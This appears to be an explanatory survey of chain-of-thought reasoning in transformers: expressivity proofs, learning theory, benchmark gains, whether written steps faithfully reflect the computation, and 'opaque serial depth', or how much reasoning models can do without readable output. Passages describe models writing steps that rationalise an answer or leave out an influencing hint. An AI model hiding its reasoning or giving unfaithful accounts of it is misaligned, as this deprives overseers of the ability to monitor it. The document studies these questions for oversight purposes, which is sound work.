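Transformers that can write polynomially many tokens can solve exactly the problems in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal believed this was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. For example, a model can check whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets by writing out an ordinary search in about $n^2$ tokens.

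How much this adds to a single pass depends partly on unproven conjectures. If TC0 equaled P, a single pass could do as much as any chain of polynomial length, provided its vectors could lengthen with the input. The gain is certain at constant precision, because a chain of linear length can compute parity and a single pass cannot. It is also certain for the series of lookups that Chen, Peng and Wu studied, because even a narrow model with few layers can write down each answer and use it for the next lookup.

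### One token for each logic gate

Li and colleagues also showed that any problem solvable by circuits with $T$ gates can be solved by transformers of constant depth and constant precision that write a chain of about $T$ tokens. The transformers' vectors need about $\log n$ entries, just enough to give each position a different label.

The model writes the output of one gate at a time. Take the majority circuit for three bits, with two-input gates, and the inputs $a=1$, $b=0$ and $c=1$:

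| Gate | Computes | Token written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a\wedge b$ | 0 |
| 2 | $a\wedge c$ | 1 |
| 3 | $b\wedge c$ | 0 |
| 4 | gate 1 $\vee$ gate 2 | 1 |
| 5 | gate 3 $\vee$ gate 4 | 1 |

The whole chain is 0 1 0 1 1, and its last bit is the answer. The positional encoding at each position specifies the type of the next gate and where its two inputs are. Attention fetches the two bits, and the feedforward sublayer applies the gate. Each pass computes only one gate, however deep the circuit is, because the earlier results have been fed back in as input tokens.

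With polynomially many tokens, this construction covers a class called P/poly, which is larger than P, because Li and colleagues allow a different transformer for each input length. Each has different wiring in its positional encodings, and no algorithm has to be able to generate that wiring. For example, if all computer programs are numbered, one problem in P/poly is to decide, for every input of length $n$, whether program $n$ ever halts. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every $n$, but for any particular $n$ the answer is a fixed yes or no, which a tiny circuit can output while ignoring its input. The extra power comes from facts built into the positional encodings in advance, not from writing steps. Merrill and Sabharwal use the same weights at every length, which limits their class to P.

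### How short can a chain be?

These constructions show how many tokens are enough, but a cleverer model might need fewer. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, proved limits on this that don't rely on any unproven conjecture. They studied transformers in which every head reads only the position with the highest score, and found both a minimum chain length and a chain that comes close to it:

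| Problem | Minimum length | Length of a known chain |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of $N$ bits | $N$ | $N$ |
| Multiplying two $N$-digit binary numbers | $N$ | $N\log N$ |
| Median of $N$ numbers | $N$ | $N$ |
| Route through a network with $E$ one-way streets and $V$ junctions | $E\log V$ | $E\log V$ |

All lengths leave out constant factors. The multiplication method taught in school takes about $N^2$ steps, and the shorter chain uses the Fourier transform instead.

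The proof for parity first fixes some of the input bits so that the attention heads attend to them. Most bits remain free, but each vector computed from the input now depends on at most a constant number $c$ of them. A token in the chain can depend on more, but only through the $L$ layers and $H$ heads of the pass that produces it. Fixing about $cHL$ further bits per token is therefore enough to determine the entire chain, including the answer. If the chain were much shorter than the input, some bits would still be free, and flipping one would change the parity but not the answer. The chain's length must therefore be at least a constant fraction of the input length $N$.

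For finite automata, a transformer of this kind needs no chain if the problem is in AC0 and one of linear length otherwise. Tracking five objects includes parity as a special case, so writing one order per swap is optimal up to a constant factor. The content of the tokens also matters, because a model that writes only dots before its answer needs a chain longer than any polynomial in $N$ to compute parity.

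The bounds describe the worst input of each length, and they depend heavily on the type of attention. Heads that average over many positions can do more, and some transformers with such heads can in principle compute parity with no chain. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic kind of attention would allow much shorter chains that a model could learn.

### Running ordinary algorithms

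Estimates based on Turing machines overstate how many tokens a chain needs. A Turing machine's head moves one cell at a time, and each move takes a token, so reaching a value stored a thousand cells away takes a thousand tokens. Real computers fetch a value from any address directly. Imitating $t$ steps of such a computer on a Turing machine can take about $t^2$ steps, and so about $t^2$ tokens.

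Li, Svete and colleagues avoid the detour with a construction in which each instruction adds an address and a value to the text, such as "17: 5". To read address 17, the model attends to the latest entry with that address, so it doesn't have to track a head position. If the computer's numbers have $w$ bits, each instruction takes about $w^2$ tokens, or about $w$ if the program doesn't multiply or divide.

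Sorting 1,000 items takes about 10,000 steps on an ordinary computer and up to 10 million on a Turing machine simulating that computer. At 14 tokens per instruction, the direct method takes about 140,000 tokens. These figures leave out constant factors. The token count can't be reduced much, because writing down a $w$-bit number takes about $w$ tokens from a fixed alphabet.

The version with an ordinary transformer and ordinary tokens needs vectors whose length grows as $(\log n)^2$. To keep the width fixed, Li, Svete and colleagues had to change this setup. One version feeds whole vectors back into the network instead of tokens, and another adds a linear recurrent layer, as in the hybrid models described earlier.

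### Hard attention and numerical precision

Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation assumes hard attention, in which a head puts all its weight on the highest score and splits it equally if there is a tie. It also assumes that the number of bits per number can grow with the length of the text. Both assumptions matter because the hash gives large numbers vectors that point in almost the same direction. A query for cell 100 scores 1 against the right key and about 0.999999995 against the key for cell 101, and in 32-bit arithmetic both scores round to 1. Even with perfect arithmetic, softmax would split its weight almost evenly between the two unless the model multiplied its scores by around a billion. In two smaller departures from standard designs, a position can't attend to itself and a sublayer can normalise just part of a vector.

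Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, proved that a model of fixed size can compute anything a Turing machine can without hard attention. They simulated a counter machine instead of a Turing machine. A counter machine has only a few counters and can add to them, subtract from them and test whether they are zero, but it can still run any algorithm. It suits softmax attention, which is good at measuring what share of the text consists of a given token.

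The machine tests whether a text contains an even number of a's by starting its counter at the number of a's and repeatedly subtracting 2. The model writes a token, say "−2", for each subtraction. The counter's value is the number of a's minus twice the number of "−2" tokens, so the model never has to find a particular position. With four a's, the model writes "−2" twice, the counter reaches zero, and the model accepts. With three, the counter goes from 1 to −1, where no rule applies, and the model rejects.

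Counting alone ignores order, and Jiang and colleagues show that it can't recognise palindromes. So they add a positional signal that relates each position to the binary digits of the text's current length. The model writes filler until the length, in binary, encodes the input. For a 50-bit input, this takes at least $2^{51}$ tokens, or more than two million billion. The theorem settles what softmax attention with this type of positional signal can compute, but the method requires too many tokens to be usable.

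Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, found a far more efficient simulation by letting the model grow slowly. They store positions as binary digits instead of fractions, so neighbouring cells have clearly different keys. Every value in the residual stream should be −1, 0 or 1, and after each attention layer a feedforward sublayer corrects errors of up to a quarter. The model finds the last visit to a cell by binary search, which takes a number of layers proportional to the number of digits. Both depth and width therefore grow with the logarithm of the running time, so a million steps need about twice the depth of a thousand. They calculate that the 16-bit format common in practice is precise enough for contexts of about $10^{38}$ tokens.

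Their comparison of the main constructions shows what each one gives up. Here $t$ is the number of steps of the Turing machine and $s$ is the amount of tape it uses:

| Construction | Attention | Bits per number | Size of model | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Hard | $\log t$ | Fixed | $t$ |
| Li and colleagues (2024) | Softmax | Fixed | Width grows as $\log t$, with separate wiring for each problem | $t\log t$ |
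| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax | $t$ | Fixed | Exponential in $t$ |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | Softmax | $\log\log t$ | Depth and width grow as $\log t$ | $t$ |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, with summaries | Softmax | $\log\log s$ | Depth and width grow as $\log s$ | $t$ |

Real models resemble the last two rows more than the first, since engineers make them larger while keeping precision low. In small transformers that Brösamle and Eckstein trained to solve Sudokus, adding layers also improved performance on long chains, but using 32-bit numbers did not.

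All of these proofs show only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them.

### How much context does a chain need?

Most of the simulations keep the whole chain in context, so a computation of a billion steps needs a context of a billion tokens. Most of those tokens are obsolete because later entries have replaced them. In the swap example, a model could delete every order except the latest and continue.

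Brösamle and Eckstein's version with summaries does this for Turing machines. The model writes a stretch of steps, then a summary of the tape, the state and the head position, and continues from the summary alone. The context then needs to be only about as long as the tape the machine uses. If the model summarises too often, it uses most of its tokens to copy the tape, and if it waits too long, the context fills up. Spacing the summaries in proportion to the length of the tape keeps the total number of tokens near $t$.

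*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) makes this link between context and memory exact. It proves that a transformer with fixed weights and precision and a window of about $s(n)$ tokens can solve the same problems as a Turing machine with about $s(n)$ tape cells. The construction uses the window as a queue through which the tape's contents circulate, and simulating one step of the machine takes several tokens. Since a universal Turing machine can run any program it receives as input, the theorem implies that a single transformer could compute anything computable, given the right program in its prompt and a long enough window.

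No deployed model has a context window that grows as needed. Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position* that most proofs of Turing-completeness therefore describe a family of models, with longer windows or more precise numbers for longer inputs, rather than a single model. They ask what one model can do when its window, precision and weights are fixed and a simple procedure decides which text it sees.

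If the procedure summarises old text whenever the window fills up, the system is a finite automaton. It cannot check additions of unlimited length, for example, because the digits eventually no longer fit in the summary. But the limit is high. A window of a million tokens, with a vocabulary of 131,072, holds 17 million bits, or about two megabytes. Strictly speaking, a laptop is also a finite automaton, since its memory is finite.

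Other procedures give the same model more power. One keeps the text outside the window in a queue. At each step, the model reads the tokens at the front, its new token joins the back, and the front token drops out. Cui and colleagues show that this system has as much power as a Turing machine whose tape is as long as the input, even if the model sees only two tokens at a time. If the model can read and write an external memory without limit, the system is Turing-complete. It is also Turing-complete if the surrounding software can run Python programs, but that result holds whatever the transformer does.

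## Do trained models learn to use intermediate steps?

Whether training finds the weights required by these proofs depends largely on what the training examples contain. In the swap example, a model trained only on lists of swaps and their final orders would have to discover that writing down the order after each swap helps. A model trained on fully worked lists only has to learn one small step, which is repeated many times in the examples.

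### Learning from worked examples

Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, shows how much worked examples help, even with a very weak predictor. A linear predictor multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. It cannot compute the exclusive or (XOR) of two bits $a$ and $b$, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. If it can write one intermediate bit and read it back, it can:

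$$y_1=1\ \text{ if }\ a+b\ge 2,\qquad y_2=1\ \text{ if }\ a+b-2y_1\ge 1.$$

The first bit is the AND of $a$ and $b$, and the second is their XOR. With a longer chain, each token can act as one gate of a circuit, so linear predictors can compute anything a Turing machine can compute in polynomial time.

Learning to use intermediate steps can also be efficient. In a worked example, each token is the correct answer at its own position and an input at later ones. This splits learning XOR into two linear problems, which simple algorithms can solve. If standard cryptography is secure, no algorithm can efficiently learn every function of this kind from inputs and final answers alone.

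However, the training data must contain the steps. Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens a task needs its length complexity, and shows that a shorter chain can make learning harder. Suppose a model must learn to find the parity of some unknown subset of 60 bits. If each step combines two bits, the chain may need 59 steps, but the model has only 1,770 possible pairs to consider for the first step. Combining ten bits at a time reduces the chain to at most seven steps but raises the number of possible sets for the first step to 75 billion.

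Malach also trained a 775-million-parameter network without attention on written-out multiplications of four-digit numbers. It got 96.9% of new multiplications exactly right, while GPT-4 got 5.3%. GPT-4 had no such special training, so the comparison mainly shows the value of the data. But good data was not always enough, since a 70-million-parameter transformer trained on the same kind of worked examples got only 72% of individual digits right.

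### How many examples does a long chain need?

Malach allows a different predictor at each step, so the number of training examples needed grows with the length of the chain. A language model uses the same weights at every step, and *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) shows that this allows long chains to be learned from far fewer examples.

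Their results depend on the VC dimension $d$ of the set of functions that the learner chooses from. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the set contains a function for every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. The larger it is, the more examples the learner needs. For chains of $T$ binary tokens, Joshi and colleagues proved that about $d\log T$ worked examples are enough. If the examples show only final answers, the learner may need about $dT$ of them.

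The gap arises because a learner that sees only the final answer has to guess the intermediate tokens. Up to $2^{T-1}$ different chains of $T$ tokens could have led to that answer. A worked chain instead gives the learner $T$ ordinary training examples, each with a known text and a known next token.

In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (April 2026), Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran removed the dependence on $T$ for worked examples, though their bound has an extra factor that can be exponential in $d$. They also found that with only final answers, the number of examples needed can grow with $T$ at almost any rate from not at all to linearly.

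*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) removed that extra factor in November with a simple method. The method draws random samples from the training examples, trains one predictor on each, and has the predictors vote on every token. Any one predictor may make a mistake somewhere in a long chain, but predictors tend to make mistakes at different steps, so the majority is usually right throughout. For a 99% chance that the guarantee holds, 18 predictors are enough for chains of 1,000 tokens and 28 for chains of a million.

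| Source | Training examples show | Examples needed, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | Final answer | At most $dT$ |
| Joshi and colleagues | Every step | $d\log T$ |
| Hanneke and colleagues | Every step | Independent of $T$, but up to exponential in $d$ |
| Altabaa and colleagues | Every step | $d$ |

The table gives the number of examples for a fixed accuracy and a binary vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the last bound may be about 17 times the true minimum.

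Even with enough examples, a computer may not be able to find the right function. Joshi and colleagues show this for linear predictors that read the last few bits of the text. If the training examples include worked steps, finding weights that fit them is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve in polynomial time. If the examples include only final answers, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these predictors, assuming that constant-depth threshold circuits are hard to learn. That assumption holds if, for example, RSA encryption is secure.

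The theory is encouraging for real transformers, but it is not a guarantee. It assumes that some function in the set generated the training data without error, and that the learner can find a function that fits every token. Gradient descent on a large neural network is not guaranteed to find such a function.

### Is it the extra information or the re-reading?

Worked steps could help a model in two ways, by giving it more correct answers to learn from and by giving it intermediate results to read back. To separate these effects, Li and colleagues trained small transformers under three conditions. In the first, the models learned to give only the final answer. In the second, called "hint", they also had to predict the partial results while reading the problem, but never received those results as input. In the third, they wrote the partial results as a chain of thought and could read them.

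| Task | Partial results | Without re-reading | With a written chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add numbers modulo 7 | Running totals | Shallow models did well at moderate lengths with hints | Better, especially on long inputs |
| Combine shuffles of five objects | Order so far | About 20% in most cases | Solved |
| Square a number repeatedly modulo a prime | Each square | Hard to learn | One layer is enough |
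| Evaluate a logic circuit | Value of each gate | Much worse, especially with few layers | Large gain |

The 20% on shuffles is what a model would get by guessing a number from one to five. In repeated squaring, starting from 3 and working modulo 11 gives 9, 4, 5 and 3. Cryptographers believe that, for suitable numbers, no method reaches the final result much faster than doing the squarings one after another.

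The models trained for a million steps on each task and length, with 64 fresh examples per step. Li and colleagues counted a chain as correct only if the model predicted every token in it correctly, given the correct tokens before it. A model that passes this test and always picks its most probable token will also write the whole chain correctly by itself.

The models with hints learned from the same partial results as the models with chains, but still did worse on the three serial tasks. The extra information therefore cannot explain the whole gain. Being able to read the results back also mattered, as the theory of fixed-depth networks predicts. However, the researchers designed the chains, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a model would discover useful steps without being shown them.

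### When worked steps are rare

Most writing leaves out some of the reasoning behind it. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) imitates this with training data that mixes long and short answers to one problem, finding the parity of 50 random bits. A quarter of the answers give the running parity after every bit, and the rest give only the final parity.

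After 12.8 million examples, the models had learned to write correct long answers. But when they always chose the most probable token, they gave short answers and were right only half the time, no better than guessing.

A short calculation explains this. Let $p$ be the share of long answers in the data. The first bit of a long answer is simply the first bit of the input. A short answer has the same bit half the time, by coincidence. Once the model has written this bit, long answers account for a weight of $p$ in favour of continuing and short ones for $(1-p)/2$ in favour of stopping. It continues only if

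$$p>\frac{1-p}{2},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac13.$$

In the experiments, the threshold was close to one third. At a quarter, the model has learned how to solve the problem but stops after one bit.

Reinforcement learning quickly solved this. Suppose the model samples its answers at random. A quarter are long and correct, and three quarters are short, of which half are correct by luck. If training keeps only the correct answers, long ones make up

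$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.375}=40\%$$

of them. In the next round the share rises to 57%, then to 73%. After a single round it is already above one third, so the most probable answer is now a long one. In the experiments, which used several reinforcement learning algorithms, accuracy typically rose from chance to 100% within a small number of training steps, while the answers grew from one token to 50. Starting this phase too early could fail, because the model had not yet learned the long form well enough.

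Even a shallow transformer can compute parity in one pass, without written steps, so the network was large and deep enough for the task. But it had difficulty learning to do this from short answers, and written steps made the task easier to learn. Tsilivis and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they trained Llama models with eight billion parameters on mixtures of long and short answers to mathematics problems.

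In these experiments, reinforcement learning made a rare procedure common, but the model had learned the procedure from worked examples.

### Discovering the steps from rewards

In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove that, in a simple case, a reward for the final answer can teach a model a procedure that nobody has shown it. The model receives the links of two separate chains in scrambled order, followed by a starting point. It has to name the end of the chain that contains this point, and may write other points first. Training rewards it only if its final answer is correct.

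The obvious method is to follow the chain one link at a time. The proof concerns a one-layer transformer with simplified attention, initialized with a slight bias toward moving forward rather than back. If enough of the training problems start close to the end, the model learns this method in time polynomial in the length of the chain, and can then use it from any starting point. If every problem starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, training takes exponentially long.

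Easy problems matter because an untrained model rarely gets through a long problem without losing its place. Suppose each step has a 20% chance of taking it to an unrelated point. From there, it is equally likely to finish at either end, so it has a 50% chance of being rewarded. With two links left, the model avoids such a jump 64% of the time. With 50 links, it does so only about once in 70,000 attempts, so the rewards provide almost no information about which steps were good.

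Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, with systems of equations in which some variables depend on others. They scored each version on problems of difficulty 15:

| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The third version did well on problems harder than any in its reinforcement training. Training on very easy problems alone did not work. The 52.9% is poor, but the theorem predicts a worse result, because training on hard problems alone should leave the model almost unchanged. A general-purpose model has also been trained on plenty of worked mathematics, so this test does not show that it developed its method from scratch.

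### Gains in large language models

Researchers were letting language models write out intermediate steps before most of this theory existed. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) cites several early results. Nye and colleagues gave models a "scratchpad" to write their working, which raised accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 8.8% to 20.1%. Cobbe and colleagues trained a six-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, and its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when they trained it to leave out the steps. Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that prompting a model to reason in steps beat direct answers on such problems only once models reached around 68 billion parameters.

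Much smaller models now benefit. In August 2026, Kurtulush compared direct answers with step-by-step answers from three models released in 2024. For direct answers, the models could write at most 32 tokens on most tests, 64 on MATH and 256 on the programming test. For step-by-step answers, the limit was 2,048. The table gives the percentage correct without and then with written steps:

| Test | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
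|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

The gains on mathematics are very large, while those on general knowledge and science are small or absent. Written steps did not make models worse at MMLU, although Kurtulush had predicted they would. In programming, the steps helped the largest model and badly hurt the smallest, for reasons that remain unclear. The programming comparison is also harder to interpret because 256 tokens leave room for intermediate work in the code itself.

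Within GSM8K, direct answers became less accurate as problems required more calculations. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was right on 54% of problems with one calculation and 18% of those with four to six. With written steps, it scored 98% and 92%. Memorised answers do not seem to explain the gap. When Kurtulush used versions of the problems with different names and numbers, written steps still raised accuracy by 60 to 65 percentage points.

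In a larger analysis cited by Kurtulush, Sprague and colleagues covered more than 100 papers and also found that the gains were mostly in mathematics and symbolic reasoning. On MMLU, 95% of the gain came from cases where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

None of Kurtulush's three models has a built-in reasoning phase before its answer, so the figures may not carry over to newer models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length.

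### From test scores to complexity classes

Kurtulush explains the pattern with complexity theory, labelling GSM8K and MATH as P-complete, MMLU and ARC as TC0, and HumanEval as L. On this account, written steps help with tasks that are too serial for a single pass.

The measurements do not support such a specific claim. A fixed list of test questions has no complexity class, because its inputs do not get longer. If we extend a test to inputs of every length, its class depends on how we extend it. GSM8K problems, for example, take two to eight calculations. If we let the numbers get longer but keep the limit of eight calculations, the arithmetic is in TC0, because addition, multiplication and division are all in TC0 and a sequence of eight constant-depth circuits still has constant depth. Kurtulush gives the same class to the tests where steps hardly mattered.

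The theorem behind the study, Chen, Peng and Wu's bound on series of lookups, doesn't help either, because for the smallest model it applies only to prompts of about $10^{10^{34}}$ tokens. Kurtulush acknowledges this and treats the theorem as motivation rather than a prediction.

The classification of the tests is also questionable. Kurtulush had another language model classify the computation each question required, and it agreed with the study's label on only 1.5% of ARC questions and 4.3% of HumanEval questions. The programming scores are inconsistent as well. The breakdown by difficulty implies that the largest model solved about 16% of the tasks without written steps, but the main results give 62%, so it would be unwise to draw conclusions from that part of the breakdown.

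Problems with more calculations require more total work as well as more sequential work. Writing more tokens gives the model more of both, so, as Kurtulush concedes, the results can't separate the effect of serial depth from that of the amount of computation. The high scores on ARC and MMLU may also partly reflect questions that the models saw in training. The study does show that these models are bad at multi-step calculation when they have to answer at once, which is useful to know even without the complexity classes.

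Yuan and colleagues drew a similarly hasty conclusion in February 2026. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was then 29.2%, and they took this as a sign that discrete reasoning is intrinsically difficult. Later models have scored higher, and a low score may reflect what training has achieved so far rather than what the architecture allows.

### Does the answer depend on the written steps?

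A model can write sensible steps before a correct answer without using them. In the swap example, the fourth order is CEBAD, and the last swap turns it into CBEAD. Suppose someone changes the fourth order to CEBDA before the model continues. If the model computes its answer from the written order, it will now answer CBEDA. If it has worked out the order in some other way, it will still answer CBEAD, and the written steps only report or rationalise that computation.

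The controlled experiments give good evidence that models can compute an answer from intermediate results they have written. Li and colleagues' models failed to combine shuffles when they could not read the partial results back. Tsilivis and colleagues' models got the parity right when they wrote the running totals and guessed when they did not. In the hangman tests, models lost track of their secret word when the interface deleted the reasoning that contained it.

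The evidence from general-purpose models is less direct. Li and colleagues mention an experiment in which Wei and colleagues had a model write a row of dots in place of its steps, using as many as the problem seemed to need. It did no better than when it answered directly, so extra tokens alone were not enough there. (Models trained to use such filler are a separate matter.)

Other studies that Li and colleagues cite found that worked examples in a prompt can help even when their reasoning is wrong. The mistakes were in the examples, not in the steps that the model then wrote for its own problem. The model may have copied the format of the examples and filled it with correct reasoning, so the content of its own steps could still matter.

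The models answered many ARC and MMLU questions correctly without writing anything first. When they do write an explanation, it may justify an answer they would have given anyway. The scores alone aren't enough to tell whether this is so, because the average can stay the same even when individual answers change. The smaller Qwen model scored 90.5% on ARC both with and without written steps, but it got 39 questions right only with them and another 39 right only without them.

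Rewarding correct answers does not guarantee an accurate account of how the model reached them. In the chain-following task, Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that a model could earn almost the full reward even if it moved back and forth along the right chain for arbitrarily long before reaching the end. In practice, training favoured orderly steps. On equation problems with a single chain of dependencies, another language model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions as first tracing the chain back and then calculating forward.

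Those solutions were clear and probably useful to the model, but useful steps can still omit something that influenced the answer. Suppose a prompt mentions that a professor favours option B, and the model argues for B from the facts without mentioning the professor. Even if every step is correct, reading the argument would not show whether the remark mattered. We would have to remove the remark and see whether the answer changed.

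## How much can a model work out without writing it down?

Part of the work behind an answer happens inside the network, between one token and the next. To measure how much serial work could happen there, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth as the longest chain of simple operations, each smaller than a layer, that a model can perform between two points that a person can read.

### Counting the steps

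We can treat the network as a circuit whose wires carry numbers instead of bits. A gate can add or multiply two numbers, pick the larger or smaller one, or apply a function such as the exponential to a single number. The number of steps is the number of gates on the longest path through the circuit. Multiplying a thousand pairs of numbers takes one step, because all the multiplications can happen at once. Adding up the thousand products takes ten steps, because the circuit adds them in pairs and each step roughly halves how many numbers remain.

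Their worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

| Layer | Multiply | Add | Zero the negatives | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total is 9. Formally, the depth of a network $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ is

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta)=\min_{C}\;\max_{P\text{ in }C}\;\mathrm{length}(P),$$

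where $C$ ranges over circuits that compute the same function and $P$ over the paths through each circuit. The circuit's size must be polynomial in the number of weights, which rules out a table of all the answers. For a language model, we cut the circuit at every readable point and take the depth of the deepest piece. In an ordinary transformer every token is readable, so the deepest piece is a single forward pass.

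For Google's open Gemma 3 models, the count at the longest supported context is:

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

In the smallest model, 22 layers attend only to the latest 512 tokens and take 169 steps each. The other four attend to the whole context and take 181 steps each when it is 32,768 tokens long. The remaining 48 steps come from looking up the embedding, applying a final normalisation and scoring the vocabulary. Doubling the context would add only eight steps.

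Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figure of 4,490 is the number of steps in one circuit that does the model's computation, not the number of steps in a train of thought. The definition asks for the shallowest possible circuit, but nobody knows how to find it, and it might need far fewer steps. (Their automatic calculator, which misses some shortcuts, gives 5,728 for the same model.) Many of the steps are also routine operations such as normalisation, which by their rules accounts for 82 of the 169 steps in a local layer. The bound depends only on the architecture, so it would be the same for a Gemma with random weights.

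The measure is more useful for comparing designs. The calculator gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses about the same number of weights per token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that mixture-of-experts models are shallower. But their example also had only 28 layers to Gemma's 48, which may explain part of the difference.

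The differences between architectures are much larger. With $L$ layers, $T$ tokens, vectors of $D$ numbers and $K$ unread intermediate steps, the bounds grow as follows:

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer that writes readable tokens | $L(\log T+\log D)$ |
| Recurrent network | $(L+T)\log D$ |
| Transformer that feeds back $K$ hidden vectors | $KL(\log T+\log D)$ |
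| Model that keeps rewriting a lasting store of vectors | No limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

If Gemma 3 1B fed its final vector back 100 times instead of writing 100 tokens, its bound would rise from about 4,500 to about 450,000. The recurrent row describes classical recurrent networks and overstates the depth of linear recurrent layers such as DeltaNet, because a circuit can merge their updates in pairs.

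Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* defines a version of the measure to go with a proposal that AI companies disclose how much unwritten reasoning their architectures allow.

### Several hops in one go

To see how much of this capacity models use, researchers ask them questions with several hops and require an immediate answer. "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" has two hops, because the model must recall that Tesla died at 86 before it can recall that element 86 is radon.

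A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without taking both hops, because it may have seen the first and last items together in training or guessed a common answer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, removed questions whose first item and answer might have appeared together in training. Balesni and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained models on invented facts, so that the models could not have memorised the answers. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one, so storing a fact is evidently not enough to make it usable in the middle of a chain.

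Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, used natural facts but chained unrelated ones, as in "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + (atomic number of Rubidium))?" Always giving the most common answer to a type of question would score under 5%. The table shows accuracy without and then with the numbers from 1 to 300 inserted between the question and the answer:

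| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% → 31% | 5% → 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% → 60% | 18% → 34% |

GPT-4, from 2023, scored 9.7% and 3.9%. Every model scored at or near chance on four hops. The Gemini figures are less certain because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

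In a 2023 wager, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that in 2026 language models would still be unable to add the atomic number of uranium to Euler's age at death without written steps. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got this right 128 times out of 128. Both did worse on Gao's harder question, which adds a step by asking for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini got that right about 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, and Opus 4.5 never did.

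Greenblatt then built larger sets of both kinds of question. On sums of two facts, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% and Gemini 89.0%. When the models had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, the scores fell to 7.3% and 36.0%. A model can recall the two facts at the same time, but it needs their sum before it can look up the element.

The difficulty depends on more than the number of hops. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 followed two or three hops perfectly and four hops more than 75% of the time. So the model has enough layers for four lookups in a text. Recalling facts from the weights probably takes more layers, which fits the earlier finding that the first answer often emerges too late for the second step to use it.

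Newer models do better. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, an informal test on LessWrong, found no reasoning in the model's output and a reported count of zero reasoning tokens. Its author calls the study unsystematic and acknowledges that the model may skip some of the intermediate steps.

Other researchers measure unwritten reasoning by how long the same task takes a person. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that GPT-5.5, without writing out its reasoning, can answer questions that take people about three minutes with 50% reliability. The length of task that models can handle this way has doubled roughly every year since 2019. For software tasks with written reasoning, it has doubled about twice as fast. The two rates have differed since GPT-4, and most gains since then have come from writing the reasoning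 out.

The forecast in that work was about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra seems to have reached that in 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a result in line with the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes, which was based only on mathematics. The paper's figure is rough, because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks and the researchers had to add imaginary harder ones to fit a curve. Minutes also don't translate into serial steps, because a person may spend half an hour working through step by step what a network can recall or compute in parallel.

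### Dots, numbers and repeated questions

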